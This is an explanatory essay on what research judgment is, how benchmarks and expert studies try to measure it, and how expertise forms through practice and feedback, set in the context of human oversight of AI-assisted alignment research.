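# How research judgment is acquired through practice and how long it takes

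## What is research judgment, and how can it be tested?

Research judgment is the ability to decide well which problems, methods and results deserve effort or trust before anyone knows the answer. Scientists rely on it when they pick a topic for the next two years, drop an experiment halfway through, or decide whether to believe a colleague's paper. They usually call it research taste, especially when they mean the choice of problems and experiments. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* (2025), a glossary entry on a website for researchers, defines it as the intuition that leads people towards productive lines of inquiry. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) emphasizes that the judgment has to come before the outcome. Defining taste as intuition doesn't establish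 whether a person's intuition is any good, so it has to be tested in some way.

Research judgment has become a pressing concern in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue that people may have to hand much of this research to AI systems, because automated AI development could create risks faster than human researchers can deal with them. Someone would still have to oversee the work by setting its direction and deciding whether to rely on its results. Companies seem to have kept that role for people so far. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Overseers cannot always wait for results to test their judgment,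 because some alignment questions concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adds that models may come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. If overseers need ten years of hands-on research to judge such work, their supply is more or less fixed for now, but it could grow much sooner if a few months of training is enough.

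### Four decisions in one project

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, has six months, one assistant and a modest computing budget. She has noticed that a chatbot tends to agree with users when they are wrong. For example, it compliments a user who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Lena first has to choose a problem. The chatbot's habit may do harm, since a doctor might rely on such a system, or it may vanish from the next version without her help. She could spend the six months on something else instead. She will never see how the other choice would have gone.

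Suppose she goes ahead and has to choose an experiment. She suspects that the chatbot learned to flatter because the people who rated its answers during training liked agreement. Retraining the model on cleaned-up ratings would take three weeks, while reading two hundred of the old ratings to see whether the raters liked agreement would take an afternoon. Reading the ratings seems the better choice, unless she already knows what she will find. Kanke's two conditions for a useful small experiment are that nobody could easily have guessed the result beforehand and that the researcher's own forecast of it is good enough to base decisions on.

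Lena retrains the model, and the result is ambiguous. The old version endorsed the user's mistake on 36 of 100 test questions, and the new one did so on 31. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives somewhat different results, and if two identical runs can differ by six questions, a drop of five is not yet evidence of improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn saw good researchers deal with this uncertainty in a study where human experts and AI models directed experiments on eight machine-learning problems. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and the experts later rejected any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the AI models, rarely repeated an experiment from a new random starting point.

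Meanwhile another group publishes a method that cuts the rate to 4 in 100. Lena reads the paper and sees that every test question was arithmetic, where the chatbot could easily check the user's claim. She can adopt the method, try it on other questions first, or ignore it. To choose, she has to assess other people's work, which an overseer of AI research would do often.

### What judgment is apart from knowledge, skill and confidence

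Lena could know every paper on flattery in chatbots and still start with the three-week experiment. Facts help, but some evidence suggests they don't help much by themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction tasks based on recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Giving AI models background knowledge that experts had picked out for each task raised their accuracy by only about 3% on average, though people might make better use of the same facts.

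Technical skill is easier to separate, because someone else can do the technical part. In *TasteVal* the person or model under test never wrote experiment code. They described each experiment in words, and an AI coding agent, the same one for everybody, built it, ran it on a single processor and reported back. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared computing time at equal scores:

multiplier = computing time the best human attempt needed ÷ computing time the model needed

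If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempts of 24 recruited experts. So the best AI model now beats strong human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, at least on short tasks with a clear score. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and did not measure skill at choosing problems.

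Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right, is a separate test of judgment. The human experts in *SciPredict* predicted only about 20% of the results correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% for outcomes they rated hard to predict without running the experiment to about 80% for those they rated easy to predict. The AI models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcomes. An expert who is usually wrong is still worth consulting if she knows when she is likely to be right, because the laboratory can run the experiments she is unsure about and skip some of the others.

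### How a person might come by it

If a student asks Lena why she distrusts the five-question drop, she can explain random variation. She may find it harder to say why one training run "looked off" to her before she had numbers to confirm it. That is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. To the extent that judgment is tacit, students cannot learn it from a textbook.

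One candidate is deliberate practice, which is structured activity designed to improve performance, usually with feedback. A pianist does this when she repeats one hard bar forty times while a teacher corrects her, but not when she plays her favourite pieces for guests, however many hours she spends on them. Lena might do it by writing down a prediction before every experiment and going back to it afterwards.

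How well that works depends on the feedback loop, the cycle from making a judgment to learning whether it was right. Feedback on the afternoon of reading ratings arrives by evening. Feedback on the choice of problem may take years, and even then the answer is unclear because nobody ran the other project. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who has written about how people acquire taste, also stresses how slow this feedback is. Lena could therefore become very good at reading results without getting better at choosing problems.

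### Agreement with experts

An examiner could show Lena pairs of research proposals, ask her which proposal in each pair is better, and compare her answers with those of experienced researchers. This only works if the experienced researchers agree with one another. The usual check is inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges reach the same verdict on the same item.

Baig and colleagues tried it in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience and had them score 135 proposals, all written by an AI model. Working alone, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs of proposals, about what chance would give. Each then discussed the scores with one other researcher and revised them. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside it, which was 49% afterwards.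 Agreement reached 68% only for verdicts that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which one such confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and they estimate agreement on these at 77%. The test is usable, but it consists of clear cases and leaves out most of the close calls, where Lena would most need judgment.

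The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and neither was obviously mistaken.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a model of that last kind of difference. They score every proposal on six criteria, among them novelty, generality and depth, and predict a researcher's choice between proposals A and B from

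U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + r

Here each x is A's lead over B on one criterion, each w is the weight this researcher gives that criterion, and r is the sum of the adjustments that apply only in particular contexts. The researcher should prefer A when U is above zero. Two people can accept the same x values and still choose differently because their weights differ. For example, two researchers in quantum algorithms judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five.

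Fan and colleagues picked those two researchers as an illustration, so half is probably not the usual rate. Across all seven quantum researchers in the study, a model of shared taste predicted choices with a score of 0.680 out of 1, and fitting each person's own weights and rules raised the score only to 0.693. Researchers do seem to share much of their taste. But competent researchers differ in the rest, and testing judgment by agreement means marking anyone who departs from the majority as wrong. Nobody checked later which of the two quantum researchers had chosen better.

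### Prediction of experimental results

Comparing experts' verdicts with results can also show that they agree but are wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. Panels of five specialists judged which idea had performed better on a set of standard tests, for 45 pairs in their own areas of language research. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance, although individual specialists sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it, so the 75.1% reflects less agreement than it seems to. The sample is small, but it contains no sign that the panels' consensus predicted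 which idea did better.

Ratings of untested ideas have failed in a similar way. Kanke recounts two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

Predicting results is a harder test than agreement, and it has the advantage that it can show that someone is wrong. But Lena could predict a hundred dull experiments perfectly and never ask a question worth answering. The score also depends on where the forecaster sets the pass mark. In *rTaste*, AI agents set a pass mark for each experiment before it ran. Four of them tested the same hypothesis about the same paper, and three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three agents had set the mark at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

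A test with a clear score can also overstate the judgment of the person or model taking it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the multipliers of two AI models fell by roughly half, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Real projects seldom come with a scoring method. Lena had to write her own hundred questions, and it takes judgment to tell whether they were the right ones.

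### Prediction of replication

A replication is a repeat of a published study, ideally by an independent team. To test judgment, an examiner shows people the original paper, asks them to predict whether the finding will hold up, and checks their answers once the replication is done. This is close to one of an overseer's tasks, deciding whether to believe someone else's result. Sehwag and colleagues note that earlier work on predicting outcomes has mainly covered the behavioural and social sciences, so success at these predictions may not carry over to other fields.

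A finding can replicate and still mislead. If Lena repeated the rival group's study exactly, with the same arithmetic questions, she would very likely get the same figure of 4 in 100, but she would still learn little about how the chatbot treats a user who is wrong about medicine. A sound finding can also fail to replicate because the second team used too small a sample or changed something that mattered. And the test covers only whether to trust finished work, not which study Lena should do next.

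### Later citations and publication venue

The easiest test of research judgment uses existing records. People get credit for spotting a paper's promise before other researchers cite it or a selective conference accepts it. In *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two co-authors measured taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations, and asked AI models to predict it. They suspect that the measure is flawed. Citations follow attention as well as merit, so if Lena's paper came out in the month that a chatbot's flattery made the news, it would be cited often whatever its quality. Conference acceptance largely reflects the opinions of a few expert reviewers, who often disagree about the same paper.

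Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared language models' research proposals with the choices of a whole research community. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computing research, as it stood at the end of 2025. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the 11,566 papers they collected from the same areas for January to August 2026. They caution that a close match does not by itself show better research, nor a poor match worse, because weak papers count as choices just as strong ones do.

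Their results support this. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest marks from expert reviewers who did not know which texts came from AI. It scored 22.5 out of 100 overall, against 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and scored 46.9. Matching may still be somewhat informative, since the reviewers gave AI proposals with a human counterpart 54 out of 100 for expected success and those without one 47. But the reviewers based these marks on reading alone, and Zhong and colleagues did not run the proposed experiments to see which would work. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their marks.

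## When does experience produce sound judgment?

The specialists in Wen and colleagues' study knew their fields but picked the better research idea no more often than chance. The strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's work, however, handled noisy results well. In older professions, too, some people with decades of practice judge extremely well, while others do worse than a simple formula.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied professionals whose quick decisions worked, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree on many issues when they compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that whether experience helps depends heavily on what the person is trying to judge.

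### Intuition as recognition

The case for trusting experts starts with chess. In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud while they chose a move. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that novices considered more moves than masters did. The masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, which weaker players often never considered.

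In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon let players look briefly at a chessboard and then asked them to recall where the pieces had stood. Masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage therefore comes from recognizing groups of pieces they have seen in earlier games, rather than from better memory in general. Each group takes up one place in memory instead of five or six. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which bring good moves to mind without the master having to calculate every continuation.

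Simon later extended this to intuition in general, which he called "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back stored information, and that information contains the answer. Lena's feeling that a training run "looked off" may have come from its resemblance to earlier runs that went wrong.

Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco found something similar when they studied how commanders of firefighting crews make good decisions with no time to compare options (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1986). They expected commanders to narrow the choice down to two options, but found signs of a side-by-side comparison at fewer than 12% of decision points. A commander usually recognized the kind of fire, thought of one plan, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he could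 not easily fix the problem.

This explains how experienced people decide quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they decide well. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking colleagues who is good, and they seldom have a score like a chess rating to check those opinions against.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or patients' violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. The formula did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in 8.

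Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used Meehl's data on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic (broadly, out of touch with reality) or neurotic (suffering from milder troubles such as anxiety). The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic the patient seemed.

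Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the best 0.39. A formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

Goldberg then built a statistical model of each psychologist by finding the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's own ratings. He didn't use the true diagnoses, so the models could not contain any knowledge of psychosis that the psychologists lacked. Even so, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When he built the models from a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate.

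A model that copies a psychologist can be better than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while the model applies the same weights every time. The gain was modest, from 0.28 to 0.31 on average. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more, giving 0.35, because individual errors partly cancel out. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, which may be why majority voting did not help Wen and colleagues' panels.

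### The lens model equation

Goldberg's analysis used an equation that separates a judge's mistakes from the difficulty of the task. The equation comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person has to infer an outcome from cues because they cannot see it directly.

Suppose Lena rates 100 proposed experiments by how large an effect she expects, and then runs them all. For each one she has three cues: the result of a small pilot, the number of earlier studies that found something similar, and the noisiness of the measurement. Her accuracy is

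r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between her ratings and the actual results.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, which is the correlation between the actual results and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is her consistency, which is the correlation between her ratings and the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces them.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if she gives the cues the right relative weights.
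- C is the correlation between the parts of the results and of her ratings that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above 0 if she knows something useful that the sums miss, for instance that a pilot is informative only when the measurement is clean.

If Re is 0.5, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0, the second half of the equation is zero and r = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Now suppose Lena practises until she weighs the cues perfectly and applies those weights with complete consistency. G and Rs are both 1, so r = 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. She can't do better than that with a weighted sum of these cues, however many years she practises. Extra knowledge could raise the limit by making C positive, unless the rest of the result is luck. If she had instead kept her earlier G and Rs and moved to a field where Re was 0.9, she would have scored about 0.65.

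Re measures what Kahneman and Klein call the validity of an environment, or how reliably the cues a person can see predict the outcomes they are judging. Validity can matter more than who the judge is. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, compared forecasts of temperature with forecasts of rain and snow and found much greater differences between the tasks than between the forecasters.

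For Goldberg's average psychologist, Re was 0.46, Rs 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. Even a perfect weighting of the questionnaire scores would have reached an accuracy of only 0.46, so much of the problem lay in the questionnaire. But the psychologists also weighted the scores poorly despite all their training, and this reduced their accuracy more than their inconsistency did. By the same equation, they would have reached 0.31 with perfect consistency and the same weights, and about 0.40 with perfect weights and the same inconsistency.

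### Valid cues, practice and feedback

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition develops only where valid cues exist and people can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Talent matters too, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

People can learn sound judgment from experience only where there are valid cues to learn. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a sick baby shows signs that experienced nurses can pick up before a blood test does. Share prices lack such cues, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and the price would have gone up. Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands and still improves, because good bets pay off more often over many hands.

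These conditions also change how Meehl's findings can be interpreted. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to weak cues, which formulas are better than clinicians at detecting and using consistently. The clinicians in the studies had not missed any strong, obvious cues, so Kahneman and Klein deny that the findings showed clinicians to be incompetent.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives prompt and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is late, ambiguous or distorted. Weather forecasting is kind because forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and they get this feedback every day for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%.

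Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients in his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people. A more ordinary example is a manager who sees how the people she hired turned out but never learns about the ones she rejected, so she cannot tell whether her way of choosing works.

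In 1992, James Shanteau found evidence of real skill in professions including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, physicists and mathematicians. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. In the abstract of *Competence in experts*, he suggests that psychologists had disagreed about experts partly because some studied static fields such as physics while others studied predictions of human behaviour.

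Physicists and mathematicians are on the list of professions whose experts perform well, which is encouraging, but skill can vary between tasks within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on the lists of both good and poor performers. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A physicist's skill at solving inclined-plane problems doesn't show that she can tell which branch of physics will be productive in ten years.

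### Does feedback teach people the cues?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. A revised version, published under the same title in 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and has much the same conclusions.

In the 2007 version, people's accuracy averaged 0.55. Task predictability (Re) was 0.79, the judges' consistency (Rs) was 0.80, and the match between their weighting of the cues and the best weighting (G) was 0.81. These judges were considerably more accurate than Goldberg's psychologists, mainly because their tasks were more predictable. Models of the judges would have averaged 0.64.

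Karelaia and Hogarth found that, after allowing for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices but weighed the cues no better and were no more accurate overall. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined tasks closer to real working decisions and excluded studies in which people received feedback. Models again did better than people, and there was no clear evidence that the person's expertise mattered.

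People improved when they had a chance to learn the task. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 on average over about 100 practice judgments. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome helped, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the correct answer after each judgment did.

This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback, but people learn little from a single result when luck plays a large part in it. If Lena's experiment fails despite a promising pilot, she can't tell whether pilots are useless or she was unlucky. Somebody who has looked at a thousand experiments, more than she has time to run herself, can tell her how much weight a pilot deserves. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about medicine, where students first learn what thousands of studies have established and then practise on patients.

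These results do not fully apply to researchers. About four in five of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues, and a hundred practice judgments provide much less experience than ten years in a laboratory. I would therefore not conclude that research experience is useless, but the results do make it risky to assume that a more experienced person has learned the right cues.

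### Which research decisions meet the conditions

Debugging meets these conditions well. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a programmer's blog post, classes computer science as a kind environment because the computer flags errors at once. If Lena's program crashes, she can try a fix, run it again and know within minutes whether she was right, perhaps twenty times a day. But some bugs don't cause a crash. If a few test questions have slipped into the training data, the program still runs and reports an excellent score. Lena could become quick at fixing crashes and remain poor at noticing errors of this kind.

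Interpreting results can meet the conditions if a researcher arranges to check her guesses. When a model answers five fewer questions correctly, she can guess whether the drop is real, repeat the run from several new starting points, and find out by the next morning. After fifty guesses, she should have a fair sense of how much results vary by chance. If each run costs a month's budget, she will get one result and never learn whether she interpreted it correctly.

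Choosing an experiment is harder to classify because the quality of the feedback varies. Small experiments soon show whether they have answered the question, so a researcher who runs many of them gets plenty of practice. But some design decisions give misleading feedback. If Lena finds no effect because her sample is too small, the result looks the same as if there were no effect. In a 1969 study, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would use in realistic situations. They chose poorly when they relied on intuition, although they certainly knew how to calculate the answer. Tversky and Kahneman advised doing the calculation.

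When Lena judges other people's work, she has some useful cues, such as whether all the test questions were arithmetic. But she usually lacks feedback, because nobody repeats most studies. An overseer who approves an AI system's result may also lack feedback unless somebody independently checks a sample of the results.

Choosing a research programme that lasts several years mostly doesn't meet the conditions under which experience produces sound judgment. Someone who spends three years on each programme will finish ten in a thirty-year career, while a weather forecaster gets ten results in ten days. The field will also have changed between one choice and the next. The feedback can also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If a famous scientist declares a topic promising, money and good students go to it and papers follow, whether or not another topic would have been a better use of them. The declaration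 helps produce the success that seems to confirm it, as in the case of the physician with unwashed hands, though it does less harm.

A formula is unlikely to solve this. Kahneman and Klein point out that a useful one needs a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions, and research programmes mostly lack all three. It is also unclear how predictable their success is. I'd guess it is more predictable than share prices, since a researcher can at least see when a problem needs an instrument nobody has built. A long programme also involves smaller decisions with faster feedback, such as whether a method works well enough after two months to justify a third. People can learn to make those decisions well without learning to choose which programme to start.

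### How confidence grows without accuracy

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each one and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he was just as confident in his assessment of the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

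People often feel confident because the evidence fits together, even when it is weak. Suppose Lena reads five papers that all report success with the same training method. If all five use the same arithmetic questions, they share the same weakness and should count for little more than one paper. But because they agree, she may feel much surer after the fifth than after the first.

Success at one task can also make people confident about another. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, then make long-term ones with the same confidence. A researcher who is usually right about why an experiment failed may feel just as sure about where her field is going. Ordinary success can strengthen this confidence because she sees only the projects she chose. If most reasonable projects lead to a publishable paper,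 she will publish many papers even if her choices are no better than anyone else's.

Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment it comes from and the person's chance to learn it, with little weight given to how sure the person feels. This may be too pessimistic about confidence in some research tasks, because the experts in *SciPredict* were good at telling which results they could predict. Klein also thinks engineers and weather forecasters tend to know the limits of their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and their mistakes have direct consequences.

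## How many years does expertise take?

Even with good feedback, people need time to learn. The usual estimate is ten years, or 10,000 hours. Both numbers come from studies of how well chess players and musicians perform, not how well people judge research.

### The ten-year rule

In their 1973 work on chess masters, Simon and Chase noticed that nobody became a grandmaster without about ten years of intense preparation. They attributed this to how much a player has to learn. By their estimate, a master knows about as many chess patterns as an adult knows words, and most people also need about a decade to build that vocabulary.

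*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) gives further evidence for the ten-year rule. Players who learned chess after the age of 11 took an average of 11.7 years to reach international master level, and those who started younger took 16.5. Bobby Fischer, one of the few exceptions to the rule, took nine years.

The psychologist John Hayes found a similar delay among 76 classical composers. According to Simonton's *Creative development as acquired expertise*, the typical composer wrote music for a full decade before producing a masterwork. Counting from the start of musical study, the wait averaged about 20 years. Childhood alone doesn't explain the wait, although many composers began as small children, who are unlikely to write great symphonies. Composers who started after the age of ten still needed 21.5 years, while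 those who started before six needed 16.5.

Ten years is only a rough figure. Hass and Weisberg examined 2,575 songs by George Gershwin, Irving Berlin and three other Broadway composers. As Pacific Standard's *You Can't Hurry Greatness* reports, they found that careers varied too much for a fixed number of years, although the best songs came after long immersion in the field. These studies also look back at people who succeeded, so they don't show how many others worked for ten years and failed, or whether better training would have shortened the time.

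Ten years on the job can also leave a lot of room for improvement. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years of experience whose employer began paying bonuses for better work. Over the next 20 weeks, their performance rose by 58% to 97%. Most jobs reward people for using methods they already know, and mistakes are expensive, so workers have little reason to experiment. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred.

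### From ten years to 10,000 hours

To find out whether practice explains who becomes best, Ericsson and colleagues interviewed 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors had picked ten as possible international soloists and ten as good violinists. The other ten were training to be music teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 20, the best group had averaged a total of more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the future teachers about 4,600.

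Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in performance, even among experts. They saw no important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports.

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the number in his 2008 book *Outliers*, where he called 10,000 hours the magic number for true expertise. Ericsson himself rejected this. In Ericsson and Harwell (2019), *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he puts the practice needed to win an international piano competition closer to 25,000 hours, and objects that Gladwell counted concerts and ordinary work as practice. The psychologist Brooke Macnamara points out in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* that the violinists weren't world-class performers at 20. The 10,000 hours were an average for promising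 students, and nothing special happened when they reached it.

*Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (Hayes, 1990) cites a finding that University of California professors spent about 60 hours a week on teaching and research. At 50 weeks a year, they would reach the rule's 10,000 hours in a little over three years. But few of those hours resemble a violinist's practice of a difficult passage, so the total is a poor measure of how much they have practiced judging research.

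### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of 11,135 people to see how closely accumulated practice matches performance. It reported that practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games. That percentage is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, which was 0.51, so a player one standard deviation above average in practice would be about half a standard deviation above average in performance.

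They later corrected their figures slightly, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*.

| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | After correction | People in the 2014 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 321 |

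Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in predictable activities such as running, and 4% in less predictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Predictability here means how little the situation can change while a person is acting. This differs slightly from the validity of the cues, but the pattern fits the view that people learn best in stable environments.

The result also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance when people recalled it in interviews, but only 5% when they or a computer logged it as it happened. Logs are probably more accurate, although the studies that used them may have differed in other ways.

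*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students were not told the purpose of the study. The 1993 report mentions no such precaution for the interviewers, who could have unintentionally influenced the students' estimates.

By age 18, the best violinists in Cleveland had practised alone for 8,224 hours on average, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The gap between the best and the good was not statistically significant, but in Berlin it was the best who had practised more. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original study. Both samples were small, and the Cleveland students may have been more advanced than the Berlin ones, since they had entered many more competitions.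 Still, the replication supports the fairly modest conclusion that the top two groups had practised much more than the third, but that hours of practice did not distinguish the best from the good.

### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson replied that Macnamara and colleagues had mostly measured something other than deliberate practice. In his strict definition, a qualified teacher works with one student, sets a goal the student can picture, and assigns an exercise that gives immediate feedback and can be repeated. Ericsson and Harwell call practice purposeful when people design such exercises for themselves, and naïve when they simply do their jobs or play games. The 2014 analysis included hours that nursing students spent in lectures and that athletes spent watching their sport on television.

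Ericsson and Harwell kept only those of the same studies that had a sound measure of performance and an estimate of solitary or individually supervised practice aimed at improving it. This left 14 of the original 157 correlations, and practice now explained 29% of the variance in performance.

They then corrected for errors of measurement, because people can't remember exactly how much they practised fifteen years ago. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, which gives

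corrected share = 0.54² ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.61

where 0.54 is the correlation they found. By this estimate, practice explains 61% of the variance. But Macnamara and colleagues had used 0.8 for both measures as an example, and that assumption would reduce the result to about 46%. Whether practice explains most of the difference between performers therefore depends partly on how well people remember their teenage years.

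Hambrick and colleagues argue, more basically, that Ericsson changed his definition of deliberate practice over the years, sometimes requiring a teacher and sometimes not. In an earlier reply, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies they used, including several of his own that he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice.

Requiring that a teacher be involved doesn't seem to change the correlations much. In Cleveland, hours of teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than hours of solitary practice did. Ericsson and Harwell also found no significant difference between practice with and without a coach's guidance. However, these comparisons are based on hours of practice, and a good teacher might help a student get more out of each hour.

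Under the strict definition, deliberate practice requires teachers who already know which exercises work. Violin teachers have had centuries to develop such exercises, but there is no comparable set for choosing research problems. So a researcher with ten years of experience may have had very little deliberate practice at choosing problems.

### Why a weak correlation does not make practice useless

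The figure of 1% or less for professions comes from comparing people with one another. Practice can improve every one of them without producing any correlation between practice and performance, so the figure doesn't prove that practice is pointless at work.

Suppose three programmers each gain 10 points on a test for every 1,000 hours of practice. Ana starts at 60 and practises for 1,000 hours, Ben starts at 50 and practises for 2,000, and Carla starts at 40 and practises for 3,000. They all finish with 70 points. Hours of practice are unrelated to final scores in this group, but Carla would have stayed at 40 without practice.

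People differ greatly in how much practice they need. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of chess players in Buenos Aires in which the hours needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially without trying hard to improve. Hambrick and colleagues still agree that training can produce enormous gains. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

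Selection can also hide the value of practice. If a company hires only programmers who pass a hard test, a study of its programmers will leave out people with too little practice, and the remaining differences in performance will come from other things. This problem, called restriction of range, probably affects studies of scientists too, because almost everyone in them has finished a doctorate.

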